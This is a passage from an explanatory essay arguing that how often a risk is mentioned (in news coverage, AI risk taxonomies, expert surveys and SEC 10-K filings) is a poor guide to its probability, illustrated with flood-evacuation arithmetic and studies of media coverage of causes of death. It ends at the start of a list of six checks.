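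Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, tried to change both influences directly. He asked 143 Americans about 11 causes of death. Before each answer, they tried to think of either two or eight people they knew of who had died that way, and sometimes they also saw a disturbing picture, such as a car crash. Being asked for eight people rather than two raised their estimates of the death toll and the sum they would spend to save a life, and it had a stronger effect than the pictures. But the pictures only lowered people's average rating of how they felt from 18.5 to 17.4, on a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant), so the study is a poor test of how real dread would affect these judgments.

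### When it is sensible to lean high

Some of these habits may be reasonable when one mistake would do much more harm than another. Pachur and colleagues mention two public decisions that went wrong in opposite directions. German health authorities were left with 16 million expiring doses of swine flu vaccine, worth €250 million, after a pandemic less severe than people had feared. In the years before Hurricane Katrina, governments in the United States were unwilling to spend a fraction of their resources on New Orleans' levees. Wasting money on vaccine is better than contributing to the destruction of a city, so the first mistake is the better one to risk. Buying the vaccine may not even have been a mistake, given what the buyers knew.

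Harris, Corner and Hahn explain their result as self-protection. If underestimating a danger does more harm than overestimating it, a person may give a slightly high number to be safe, and his underlying belief about the probability need not be distorted.

The sum is easy to do for the river town. Suppose that moving everyone out of the old quarter for a night costs £50,000, and that leaving them there during a flood would cause £5 million of avoidable harm. The council should evacuate whenever

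$$P(\text{flood}) > \frac{£50{,}000}{£5{,}000{,}000} = 1\%$$

On a night with a 4% chance of flooding, evacuation is the right decision, even though the streets will stay dry 24 times out of 25. The council doesn't have to believe a flood is probable, or tell anyone that it is.

Caution causes trouble when people add it to the probability. Say the engineer thinks the chance of a flood is 4% but reports 8% to be safe. The emergency planner doubles it again for the same reason, and the mayor announces that a flood is "quite likely". Nobody who receives the figure can tell how much of it is evidence and how much is caution, so they can't use it for a different decision, such as whether to cancel a market at a cost of £500,000. After several dry nights, residents will also conclude that the engineer can't forecast floods, even though her original estimate was good.

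Taggart and Wilke keep likelihood and impact separate. In their system, the forecaster reports probabilities, and the weather service decides beforehand which combinations of probability and severity justify each warning. A service that considers missed floods worse than false alarms can lower the probability at which it issues a red warning, without asking the forecaster to exaggerate. Their scoring method also gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The town's announcement could likewise separate the probability from the rule for acting on it: "There is a 4% chance of flooding tonight. We evacuate the old quarter whenever the chance is above 1%."

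## Why frequent mention does not show that a risk is probable

Most residents of the river town will never see the engineer's figures, but many read the local newspaper. A reader who has seen floods in the paper 55 times this year and stolen bicycles 12 times may think that floods happen more often than bicycle thefts. That reader is using a mention count, the number of times a source names a risk, as a proxy for likelihood, because counting stories is easier than estimating the chance of a flood.

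### What a mention count is made of

Some of those mentions report an event and others do not. For any risk, over any period,

$$M = N \times m + B$$

Here *M* is the mention count and *N* is the number of events. Mentions per event, *m*, is the average number of mentions that one occurrence produces. *B* is the number of mentions with no event behind them, such as warnings, anniversaries, novels and speculation. In a year when the old quarter floods once, the (invented) figures for the town's newspaper might be:

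| | Stolen bicycles | Floods |
|---|---|---|
| Events (*N*) | 200 | 1 |
| Mentions per event (*m*) | 0.05 | 30 |
| Mentions with no event (*B*) | 2 | 25 |
| Mention count (*M*) | 12 | 55 |

Thefts were 200 times as common as floods, but the paper mentioned floods more than four times as often as thefts. In a dry year, the number of flood mentions would fall only to 25, still twice the number for thefts.

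To compare two risks, divide one count by the other:

$$\frac{M_1}{M_2} = \frac{N_1 m_1 + B_1}{N_2 m_2 + B_2}$$

If nobody ever mentions either risk without an event, both *B* terms are zero and the right-hand side becomes

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} \times \frac{m_1}{m_2}$$

This equals the ratio of the numbers of events only if *m* is the same for both risks. So the counts have the same ratio as the occurrence rates only when mentions per event are equal and talk without events is negligible, unless two errors happen to cancel out. In the town, *m* is 600 times as large for floods as for thefts, which more than offsets there being 200 times as many thefts as floods.

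Even a count that met both conditions would only record what happened in the period. If the old quarter has a 2% chance of flooding each year, *N* is zero in about 49 years out of 50. In those years every mention of a flood belongs to *B*, and the count depends on how much people are inclined to talk about floods.

*B* can be very large. *It Takes Two to Tango*, a paper on how Israeli television covered vaccination, describes Bomlitz and Brezis's earlier count of American media reports. In 2003, SARS (a new and deadly respiratory disease) and bioterrorism together killed fewer than a dozen people in the United States but generated over 100,000 reports. Real events prompted many of those reports, since SARS killed hundreds of people in other countries that year. Whether these reports belong to *B* depends on how the analyst defines the event. They do if the analyst is estimating an American's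 chance of dying of SARS.

### Why one event gets more mentions than another

The most obvious reason is that severe events get more coverage. A flood that drowns ten people will be in the newspaper for weeks, while one that wets a few cellars may get a paragraph. Suppose the paper printed exactly one story for every £100,000 of damage. Ten small floods costing £100,000 each would produce ten stories, and so would one flood costing £1 million. The number of stories would then measure total losses, not likelihood. An analyst who entered "10" as the likelihood of each kind of flood and multiplied by the damage per flood would get £1 million for the small floods and £10 million for the large one. The large flood would look ten times as serious because the analyst had counted its severity twice.

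Novelty also affects coverage. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), an analysis of American news coverage, points out that nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so tomorrow's headline would be the same as today's. Because repeated events are less novel, *m* tends to fall as *N* rises, which makes a mention count biased as well as noisy. If bicycle thefts doubled and the editor halved the number of stories per theft because they were no longer new, the count would stay the same. If he cut the number of stories per theft by more than half, the count would fall even though thefts had risen.

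Then there is the story. A murder has a victim with a name, a suspect and perhaps a trial, each of which can fill another article. *Racial and incident discrepancies in news media reporting* measured the effect of the type of death almost directly, by checking how many deaths of children in the US state of Georgia from 2014 to 2018 appeared in the news:

| Cause and age | Deaths | Deaths in the news | Share |
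|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden unexpected infant death | 524 | 10 | 1.9% |
| Drowning, 0–18 | 211 | 17 | 8.1% |
| Motor vehicle crash, 0–18 | 649 | 74 | 11.4% |
| Homicide, 1–18 | 402 | 59 | 14.7% |
| Fire, 0–18 | 55 | 11 | 20% |
| Homicide, under 1 | 59 | 15 | 25% |

Every row is about children who died, so the severity of the outcome can't explain why the shares differ so much. Sudden unexpected deaths of infants were nearly nine times as common as infant homicides, yet the news reported more of the homicides. A reader who counted the infant deaths in the news would have concluded that homicide was the more common cause. The numbers of reported deaths are small, so the thirteenfold gap between the top and bottom rows could be anywhere from about six to 28 times. The shares also measure only whether a death was reported at all, so if a reported homicide gets more articles than a reported sudden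 death, the gap in mentions per death is even wider.

The number of mentions per event can also differ between places. *Coverage of suicide deaths in newspapers and perceptions of suicide loss survivors* used interviews with bereaved people about 155 suicides in three Indian states and found that newspapers had covered about 39% of the deaths. The share ranged from 29% in Tamil Nadu to 47% in Uttar Pradesh, although with so few deaths the difference may be partly chance. If the difference is real, comparing counts of newspaper reports would make suicide in Tamil Nadu look rarer, relative to Uttar Pradesh, than it is.

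### Causes of death in the American news

Deaths are a good test of the model because officials record nearly all of them. Our World in Data compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023: the 12 leading ones, plus drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism, which all get a lot of coverage. These causes made up 76% of all deaths that year. For each cause, Our World in Data calculated its share of these deaths and its share of the articles about any of the 15 causes in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website.

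Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths and received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. Homicide's share of *New York Times* articles was 43 times its share of deaths. Terrorism killed 16 people, and its share of articles was 18,240 times its share of deaths. Accidents received roughly proportionate coverage, with 7.8% of deaths and 9.7% of the *Times*' articles. Coverage differed far less among the three outlets than it did from the death statistics, so political leaning explains little of the mismatch.

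These figures also give the number of articles per death for one cause relative to another. Heart disease caused 29% of the deaths and got 2.8% of the *Times*' coverage. Per death, the newspaper therefore covered terrorism

$$\frac{18{,}240}{2.8 / 29} \approx 190{,}000$$

times as much as heart disease. Most of that factor comes from the deaths. Heart disease killed about 42,000 times as many people as terrorism, and the *Times* still ran about four and a half times as many articles on terrorism.

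The factor of 190,000 overstates how much more attention an American victim of terrorism gets. Acisu (2025), in the method notes published under the same title, explains that the count includes articles about terrorism in conflicts, while the deaths are only those in the United States. The search terms included "hostage", and in 2023 Hamas attacked Israel and took about 250 hostages. Many of the articles must therefore have been about events whose victims are not among the 16 deaths. But even if 99 out of every 100 terrorism articles were about other countries, the factor would still be about 1,900.

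The rule for what counts as a mention also changes the result. Acisu counted an article only if its search terms came up more than once, to leave out passing references. This often removed at least half of the articles. It greatly reduced the counts for causes such as stroke and cancer, because many of their single mentions came from obituaries, which reported actual deaths. But an article on insulin prices counted towards diabetes even if nobody in it had died. The choice of outlets mattered less, since a search of more than 200 American news sources gave similar shares, with somewhat more on cancer and COVID-19 and slightly less on terrorism.

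Newspaper editors choose stories for readers who want to know what is new. Our World in Data does not ask them to cover each cause of death in proportion to the number of people it kills, which would make a newspaper dull. But it is a mistake to judge how probable a risk is by how often newspapers mention it.

A mention count can't compare two risks, and a change in the count is very weak evidence that one risk has become more or less common. A rise in articles about overdoses would mean a rise in overdoses if *m* and *B* stayed the same from month to month. In *Death in the news*, Isch tested whether coverage followed deaths for 14 causes of death. He used 823,406 articles that major American outlets published between 1999 and 2020, according to Gardiner and Allan in *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*. Coverage tended to rise when deaths rose, but changes in deaths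 accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage. Articles on Alzheimer's disease roughly followed the number of deaths, while those on cancer did not follow it at all.

Isch found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides and 36 for every death from terrorism. By his figures, a death from terrorism received about 11,600 times as much coverage as one from heart disease, far below the 190,000 for 2023. His ratio is probably lower partly because his period includes the attacks of September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people. They drew enormous coverage, but one attack with thousands of victims yields fewer articles per victim than an attack that kills two. Mentions per death can therefore vary greatly between periods, even for the same cause in the same country, so no single correction works for every count.

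How often a risk is mentioned sometimes reflects how often it occurs. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, searched a large archive of German newspapers for phrases such as "died from breast cancer" and compared the ranking by mentions with the ranking by actual frequency. The correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.74 for a mixed list running from fireworks to heart disease. It was 0.44 among types of cancer and only 0.23 among infections. In the United States, *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* ranked underlying causes, such as tobacco and poor diet, and found a correlation of −0.02. Tobacco caused nearly 16% of American deaths in 2017 but received the fewest mentions of any cause on the list.

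### Whether people copy the news

People who read distorted news plausibly end up with distorted estimates of risk. The usual explanation of how this would happen is the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman (1973) described in *Availability*. It is a mental shortcut in which people judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind.

In one experiment, people listened to a recorded list of 39 names, with either 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly said that the sex with the more famous names was more numerous. Other listeners, asked to write down the names they remembered, recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 very famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones. The recording mentioned each name once, so the error came from memory alone. News could add a second distortion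 by mentioning some events far more often than others.

Tversky and Kahneman considered ease of recall a generally valid clue to frequency, because frequent events are usually easier to remember than rare ones. It misleads when something besides frequency makes an example memorable. They suggest, for instance, that seeing an overturned car by the road makes an accident seem more probable for a while.

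Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, applied the idea to 41 causes of death. They asked 74 people, recruited through a student newspaper in Oregon, to estimate how many Americans each cause killed in a year. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told some that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the others that electrocution killed 1,000.

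People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, which Lichtenstein and colleagues called the primary bias. The secondary bias was that people overestimated some causes compared with others of similar frequency. The overestimated causes included tornadoes, floods and homicide, while the underestimated ones included asthma, diabetes and stroke. People who were given the car accident figure estimated that tornadoes killed 688 people a year, when the true figure was about 90, and that asthma killed 769, when it was about 1,900.

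The researchers then went through the local daily newspaper for 184 days in 1975. It reported no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. It reported 36 deaths from tornadoes and only 49 from heart disease. It reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death. A homicide was therefore about 12 times as likely as a suicide to be reported.

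Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that unrepresentative coverage was one source of the secondary bias, and writers have since treated it as a fact that the news distorts people's judgment. The study's data support a weaker claim. The group that estimated 688 tornado deaths also estimated 8,441 homicides and 6,675 suicides. They wrongly ranked homicide above suicide, but their ratio was only about 1.3, compared with 9.6 in the newspaper. Across all causes, the estimates also followed the true death rates much more closely than the newspaper counts did, so if people were basing their estimates on the newspaper, they were correcting most of its distortion.

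Warning people that publicity can mislead them did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave new participants 19 pairs of causes of death that earlier participants had badly misjudged, showed them the earlier answers, and asked for better ones. Some also read an explanation of how media coverage and vivid memories can mislead. Those who read it improved on 53.8% of the answers, compared with 52.4% for those who had not. Perhaps people can't undo the effect of the news even when they know about it, or perhaps the news was not the main cause of their errors.

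### Pachur's reanalysis

Lichtenstein and colleagues had not tested statistically whether people misjudged dramatic causes differently from undramatic ones. Pachur (2024) ran that test in *The perception of dramatic risks* and also looked for later studies that had repeated the work. Among 816 articles, he found only two that had measured both coverage and estimates for the same causes of death: the German study by Hertwig and colleagues, and a 2012 Swiss study by Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann.

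He classed 22 of the 41 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, and left out two that fitted neither group. For each study he ranked the causes by actual deaths, by media coverage and by people's estimates, and converted each rank to a scale from 0 to 1. For example, if floods ranked at 0.3 by deaths and 0.7 by coverage, coverage exaggerated them by 0.4. If they ranked at 0.35 by people's estimates, people exaggerated them by only 0.05.

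The table gives his results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Here, one hypothesis is that dramatic and undramatic causes get different treatment in coverage or from people, and the other is that they get the same treatment.

| Study | People | Difference in coverage | Difference in people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 74 | 750 to 1 for | 8 to 1 for |
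| Germany, 2005 | 45 | 2 to 1 for | 5 to 1 against |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 85 | 16,000 to 1 for | 5 to 1 against |
| All three together | 204 | 2,400 to 1 for | 7 to 1 against |

Coverage clearly favoured dramatic causes. The German evidence looks weak in the table, but it rises to 62 to 1 if the two groups are replaced with ratings of how dramatic each cause is, which Pachur collected from 250 people. Across the three studies, dramatic and undramatic causes differed in coverage by 0.256 on the 0-to-1 scale, or roughly ten places in a list of 41. They differed in people's estimates by 0.032, or about one place, and the data for estimates are compatible with no difference.

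The original finding held up in the 1978 data. However, Pachur sorted the causes using remarks by Lichtenstein and colleagues, who had called some causes "sensational" after seeing that people overestimated them. This makes the pattern easier to find in that data. The ratings from 250 people avoid this circularity and gave a similar result, 6 to 1 in favor of a difference.

Pachur also looked at what predicted people's estimates. All three studies had asked people about deaths among their family, friends and acquaintances. Causes that ranked high in these circles tended to rank high in the estimates, even after he allowed for their true frequency, with a Bayes factor of about 120. For media coverage, the Bayes factor was about 6 in favour of no link. Pachur calls this strong evidence, though it is only moderate on the scale he sets out. He suggests that people discount examples they know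 come from the news. This would be sensible, because in these studies deaths in people's own circles matched the national ranking better than media coverage did.

The analysis has several weaknesses. The three studies had 204 participants in total, and none is recent enough to show much about people who get their news from a phone all day. Ranks can hide large errors, since someone who overestimated every dramatic cause tenfold might still rank the causes in almost the same order. Pachur used group averages, which can differ from what any one person thinks, although the German and Swiss researchers had reached similar conclusions when they analysed individuals. Two of his main measures of coverage relied on what people remembered from the media, though the newspaper counts from 1978 also showed a distortion.

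The evidence also became less clear when Pachur added eight data sets from studies that measured only people's estimates. In the combined results, people exaggerated dramatic causes slightly when he used the ratings, and the Bayes factors were too close to 1 to be conclusive. His university's press release (Technical University of Munich, 2024) states that the extra studies confirmed his conclusion, which is more than the figures support. The evidence suggests that the news greatly distorts the frequency of deaths and that people's estimates reproduce little of the distortion, perhaps none.

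The primary bias, the tendency to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, does recur. *Perceptions of control over different causes of death*, a British study, found that people underestimated cancer and heart disease and overestimated rarer causes such as injuries and infections. The paper offers news coverage as a possible explanation. A simpler one is that people who are unsure of a number tend to guess near the middle of the range, which makes small figures too large and large figures too small. Hertwig and colleagues compared models that predict which of two causes people will call more common. One of the two best was of this kind and assumed that people know the true frequencies but pull them towards the average. The other used deaths in people's own social circles. A model based on newspaper mentions did well only for cancers.

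### Worry and beliefs about trends

Coverage may affect how worried people are even if it barely changes their estimates of how many people die. In a 2024 survey that Our World in Data cites, 33% of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely followed it. The news may have worried them, but people who already fear crime or live where there is more of it also have reason to follow crime news.

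Studies that compare countries or follow changes over time have had mixed results on whether media coverage is linked to how people see risks. Pachur mentions one study in which differences in worry between Americans and Hungarians matched differences in coverage, and another in which changes in coverage were not linked to changes in how people saw the risks.

People may also be worse at judging trends than at judging which of two causes kills more. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before, although crime rates fell a lot over the period. Constant reports of new crimes could produce that belief, because few people remember how many reports they saw last year. Pachur's analysis doesn't cover judgments of trends, since all three studies asked about deaths in a single year.

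### What people leave out when they write

People other than journalists also mention the unusual more than the ordinary. In 2013 the computer scientists Gordon and Van Durme drew attention to "reporting bias", the gap between how often things appear in text and how often they happen. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of breathing, which people do all the time but rarely write about because readers take it for granted. In the model, breathing has a very large *N* and an *m* of almost zero.

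This matters for language models, the AI systems that learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that the probability a model gives to a sentence need not be the probability of the event it describes. Part of the problem is that the people whose words the model learned from may not have reported every outcome. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin many times, writes down every head but only half of the tails. Two thirds of the written results will be heads:

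$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{2}{3}$$

A model that learned the text perfectly would give heads a probability of about 67%. Training it on more of the same notes would only increase its confidence in that wrong figure.

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) tested a similar problem in models that learn from pictures and their captions. People mention what came before or after the scene in only about 0.2% of captions, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of the captions in one large collection. The models were poor at reasoning about time, and scaling up did not fix it. They did better with colours, even though people write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana" because yellow bananas are unremarkable. A model can learn what yellow looks like from other yellow things and apply it to bananas, but it can't learn "before" this way because the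 hour before an exam looks nothing like the hour before a football match.

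## Counting mentions in expert reports, surveys and company filings

An expert who lists a risk is usually warning about something that might happen, while a newspaper that mentions a flood is often reporting one. So although expert reports look like a better source to count because experts don't need a new story every day, nearly all their mentions belong to *B* in the formula *M* = *N* × *m* + *B*, the mentions with no event behind them. Even where a risk has already done harm, the number of documents that mention it barely reflects how often it has done so. A report that lists wrongful arrests caused by faulty face recognition adds one to the count, whether there have been three such arrests or three thousand.

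### How many documents name each AI risk

The AI Risk Repository, by Slattery and colleagues, catalogues risks from 74 earlier classifications. For each of its 24 subdomains, it gives the share of documents that mention at least one risk in that subdomain. Unfair discrimination has the highest share at 63%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 60%. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, appear in 7% of documents. AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, has the lowest share at 3%.

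In a collection this small, 7% is five documents and 3% is two. All five documents that name multi-agent risks date from 2024 or 2025. The low share therefore reflects how new the subject is, and it would have been zero a few years earlier, whatever the true probability of a failure.

The rules for choosing documents also affect the counts. The review generally left out documents that covered only one category of risk or one industry, or that weren't in English. Many papers about AI welfare alone could therefore be published without changing the 3% figure.

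Slattery and colleagues don't present the shares as probabilities. They write that they "could not capture risk likelihood, severity, or interactions between risks", and they treat the low shares for AI welfare and multi-agent risks as gaps that future lists should fill. Of the entries they coded, 62% concern harm after a developer releases a system and 13% concern harm before release. They say that judging whether this balance is right would require evidence on frequency and severity that they did not collect.

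### Document counts beside severity ratings

The Delphi panel of AI specialists rated the severity of the same 24 risks, so it is possible to compare the two rankings. The table has the five risks that the panel rated most severe, plus one that it rated near the bottom. (Ties are between rounded figures.)

| Risk | Share of documents | Rank by documents | Rank by severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 60% | 2nd | Joint 1st |
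| Power centralization | 41% | 8th | 4th |
| False information | 37% | Joint 10th | 5th |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 33% | Joint 14th | 20th |
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 19th | Joint 1st |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 20th | Joint 1st |

Weapons and cyberattacks rank similarly for severity and for number of mentions, but dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics rank very differently. These two tie for first place in severity, yet only about a quarter of the documents mention dangerous capabilities and about a fifth mention competitive dynamics. Overreliance, which the panel placed 20th for severity, appears in more documents than either. Six rows from the two ends of a list can't show how well the rankings match overall, but they do show that a reader can't infer one ranking from the other.

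The mismatch doesn't prove that the documents are wrong, because the panel's ratings are also opinions and the two groups had different tasks. Panel members estimated how much harm each risk would do by 2030, whereas someone who writes a classification decides which risks to include, and may have good reason to include minor risks as well as ruinous ones.

The agreement about weapons is also less reassuring than it looks. At least two documents in the Repository have lead authors, McLean and Gipiškis, who also co-wrote the Delphi paper, and many of that paper's co-authors sat on the panel. When the same people contribute to a list and a survey, the two match partly because those people have kept the same opinions.

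### Shared sources and movable headings

Counting documents makes most sense if their writers assessed risks independently, but many didn't. A team led by Laura Weidinger at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a classification of risks from language models in 2021, a second version in 2022 and a broader one in 2023, which count as three documents. The first two each cover 13 subdomains, nearly all of them shared, and the third adds a couple more. These are three of only 12 documents in the collection that name "unequal performance across groups". Treating the three as one would lower the share of documents naming that risk from 16% to about 14%.

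Borrowing by other writers is harder to trace. The 2021 paper had 1,106 citations by November 2025, more than any other document in the collection, so many later lists probably started from it. The search method favours such connections. Slattery and colleagues found 13 of their first 43 documents by following references to and from documents they already had, and 31 more came from recommendations, some of which they requested from the writers of existing lists. These are sensible ways to find every classification, which was their aim. They are poor ways to collect independent opinions. (A writer who copies a line may of course have checked it first, in which case the copy is worth something.)

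The choice of headings can change how risks rank in the same set of documents. Unfair discrimination ranks first among the 24 subdomains, but its broader domain, discrimination and toxicity, ranks only fourth of seven, appearing in 70% of documents. Socioeconomic and environmental harm ranks second among the domains because 77% of documents mention at least one of its six subdomains, though none of the six appears in more than 44%. A journalist could truthfully report either that discrimination is the risk experts mention most or that three other kinds of risk rank above it.

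Slattery and colleagues explain that they based the domain taxonomy on the 2022 Weidinger paper, one of the documents in the count, and added or changed categories when risks from other documents did not fit. A different starting point might have produced different categories and so different shares.

The results also depend on whether one counts documents or entries. Toxic content accounts for 8% of all entries in the Repository and unfair discrimination for 6%, although nearly twice as many documents name discrimination as toxic content. Multi-agent risks and false information each account for 3% of entries, although more than five times as many documents name false information. One of the five documents on multi-agent risks covers nothing else, and a specialist who divides a subject finely can add many entries at once.

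### The panel's top three concerns

Saeri and colleagues also asked the Delphi panel a simpler question: which three of the 24 risks were they most concerned about causing harm between 2025 and 2030? These were the most common choices:

| Risk | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
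| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

"Loss of consensus reality" is the risk that personalised, AI-generated misinformation leaves people without a shared set of facts. Over a fifth of the experts chose it, but only 16% of the Repository's documents mention it, which puts it joint 21st out of 24.

The panel's choices also differ from its own severity ratings. Competitive dynamics and false information are among the five risks rated most severe but not the five most common concerns. Overreliance ranked eighth by concern and 20th by severity.

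One of two possible reasons Saeri and colleagues offer for such differences is salience, meaning that a risk comes easily to mind. Panel members rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, but could choose their concerns from the whole list. Only 111 of the 272 members claimed expertise in overreliance, so many of those who chose it may have been going by what they had read or heard.

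The other possible reason is that experts care about harms that the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The overreliance subdomain, for example, includes emotional dependence on chatbots and weaker ties between people, but none of the scale's ten columns is about loneliness. An expert who expects millions of people to withdraw from their friends could put overreliance in the top three and still struggle to rate its severity above "minor".

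The word "concerned" also lets people weigh likelihood and impact as they please. One participant chose unequal performance across groups, loss of consensus reality, and weapons and cyberattacks because all three were already happening and likely to get worse. Another could choose weapons because a single attack might kill a million people, even if they thought such an attack very unlikely. Both choices would count equally toward the 26.8%.

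### Why "chosen by 20%" is not "20% likely"

Among the experts, 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities as a top concern, and the panel's average probability of a catastrophe from them was 21.5%. The two figures measure different things, and their similarity is a coincidence.

Two well-known annual surveys, the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report and the insurer Allianz's Risk Barometer, rank risks by the share of respondents who choose them. These choices show which risks respondents put ahead of others, but not how probable they think any of them is.

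Suppose a pollster asks 100 residents of the river town which is more likely next year, a flood in the old quarter or a stoppage of the council's payment system. Here are two sets of opinions they might hold:

| | What 80 residents think | What 20 residents think | Share choosing flood | Average probability of flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | Flood 4%, stoppage 10% | Flood 12%, stoppage 10% | 20% | 5.6% |
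| Second case | Flood 50%, stoppage 60% | Flood 60%, stoppage 50% | 20% | 52% |

In both cases, 20% of residents choose the flood, but the average probability is more than nine times as high in the second. If all 100 residents in the first case agreed with the majority, nobody would choose the flood, although everyone would still give it a 4% chance.

The share also depends on how many risks each person may choose. If people chose three of the 24 risks at random, 12.5% of them would pick any given risk. If they chose only one, about 4% would. The 26.8% for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore roughly twice what chance would produce, which makes it a clear favourite even though the experts' choices were widely spread. But nearly three quarters of the experts left it out of their top three, and a headline calling it "experts' biggest fear" would obscure that.

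Similar options can split the vote. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality are close relatives. If the survey had combined them, the share choosing the combined risk would have been

$$22.1\% + 21.6\% - \text{the share who chose both}$$

That would have ranked above weapons and cyberattacks unless about 17% of the experts had chosen both, assuming their choices were otherwise the same. If the organisers of an annual survey add an alarming new option, some respondents will choose it instead of an old one, and the old risk can fall in the ranking even if everyone thinks it is as probable as before.

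A survey that asks people to choose among risks can still show what a group wants to discuss or where it would support spending, but organisers who want a probability have to ask for one.

### AI in company filings

Companies have more to lose than survey respondents if they describe a risk badly. Every public company in the United States files an annual report called a 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. One section describes the business and another lists the most significant risks to the company or its shares. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these reports, from over 7,000 companies, for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning".

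| Companies that mention AI | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the report | 13% | 51% |
| In the business section | 12% | Nearly 25% |
| In the risk section | 4% | Over 43% |

This count of mentions is reliable. The researchers checked 385 matches by hand and found only two that were not about AI. They also read 495 sentences from the 2024 risk sections of 50 companies' filings. They discarded about a tenth as headings or vague remarks such as "we use AI", and the rest concerned risks.

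It is much less clear what the rise means. A company that gives an AI-related loss a 1% chance and one that gives it a 60% chance each add one to the count. The mentions also cover different types of event. The most common are legal and competitive risks, for example that new rules will be expensive or that a rival will make better use of AI. Societal risks such as cyberattacks and fraud appear too, but the 43% does not reflect concern about rogue machines.

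Part of the rise must reflect real exposure. Companies use AI more than they did in 2020, and so do their competitors and the criminals who attack them. But the share of companies describing AI as part of their business only doubled, while the share listing it as a risk grew more than tenfold. In 2024, 26% of all companies, or about six in ten of those that listed AI as a risk, mentioned it in the risk section but not in the business section. Growing use within companies therefore can't explain most of the increase. Companies that don't use AI may still be exposed to it, since a bank can lose money to a fraudster with a cloned voice.

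Legal caution may well explain much of the rest. A company that leaves out an important risk may face SEC action, a shareholder lawsuit or, in serious cases, criminal charges against its executives, while adding a sentence about the risk has almost no downside. The SEC has repeatedly warned companies against "AI-washing" (exaggerated claims about AI) and has asked for fuller and more specific accounts of the risks. Shareholders have already sued companies for failing to warn them properly.

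Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite studies showing that companies wrote more about cyber risks after the SEC issued guidance on them. Research on climate risks found that companies had often reported too little until regulators stepped in. The 4% in 2020 may therefore have understated exposure, and the 43% may overstate it.

Companies may also imitate one another. A lawyer drafting a risk section can read competitors' reports online, and once several mention AI, leaving it out starts to look careless. Many of the statements are generic, as they would be if copied, but a cautious lawyer working alone might also write generic statements.

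The yearly percentages can't separate these causes, but the wording and timing of the reports could help. Details of an actual loss would suggest exposure, a jump in every industry straight after an SEC warning would suggest caution, and near-identical sentences spreading among clients of one law firm would suggest imitation. Without that evidence, the safest reading is that companies became much more willing to mention AI as a risk. The share that did so grew sevenfold between 2022 and 2024, and the probability of harm is very unlikely to have grown by the same factor.

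### AI risks in the news

Researchers can use news coverage of AI to compare sources that describe the same risks over the same period. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected about 31,000 English-language articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the articles that described an effect of AI and to sort the harmful effects into the Repository's seven domains.

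Socioeconomic and environmental harm was the most common domain overall, but it made up a substantially smaller share of the coverage in Israel and India than in the other four countries. Some of that difference could reflect a difference in the risk itself, because AI may threaten more jobs in one economy than in another. But this can't explain the difference within the United States, where right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious actors and misuse, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harm. The chance that a criminal will use AI to attack an American hospital is the same whichever outlet people read, so the difference must come from what editors choose to cover.

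This count also depends on how broad the headings are, since more articles will usually fall under a broader heading. Socioeconomic and environmental harm has six subdomains, from unemployment to the electricity that data centres use, while human-computer interaction, which got less attention, has two. The sample leans towards free websites because the researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, and many of the others were behind paywalls or no longer online.

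Allaham and colleagues recommend news as a supplementary source for people who assess AI risks, if they allow for differences between countries and political leanings. Journalists can uncover harms that companies would rather not report, and they helped to expose the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the authorities, aided by an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. One such well-documented investigation is enough to add a type of harm to a risk register. To estimate how likely that harm is to recur, an analyst would need to know how many authorities use similar systems and how often those systems have gone wrong.

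## When a count of mentions is a reasonable guide to probability

Some counts of reports are good evidence of how often something happens. Insurers and police forces estimate many probabilities from such counts, which works well when each report represents one event and somebody knows how many events went unreported. An analyst can use six checks to decide whether a count of mentions is good enough for this purpose.

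### Six checks, in order

1. The mentions record events that happened. Warnings, forecasts and anniversaries don't count.
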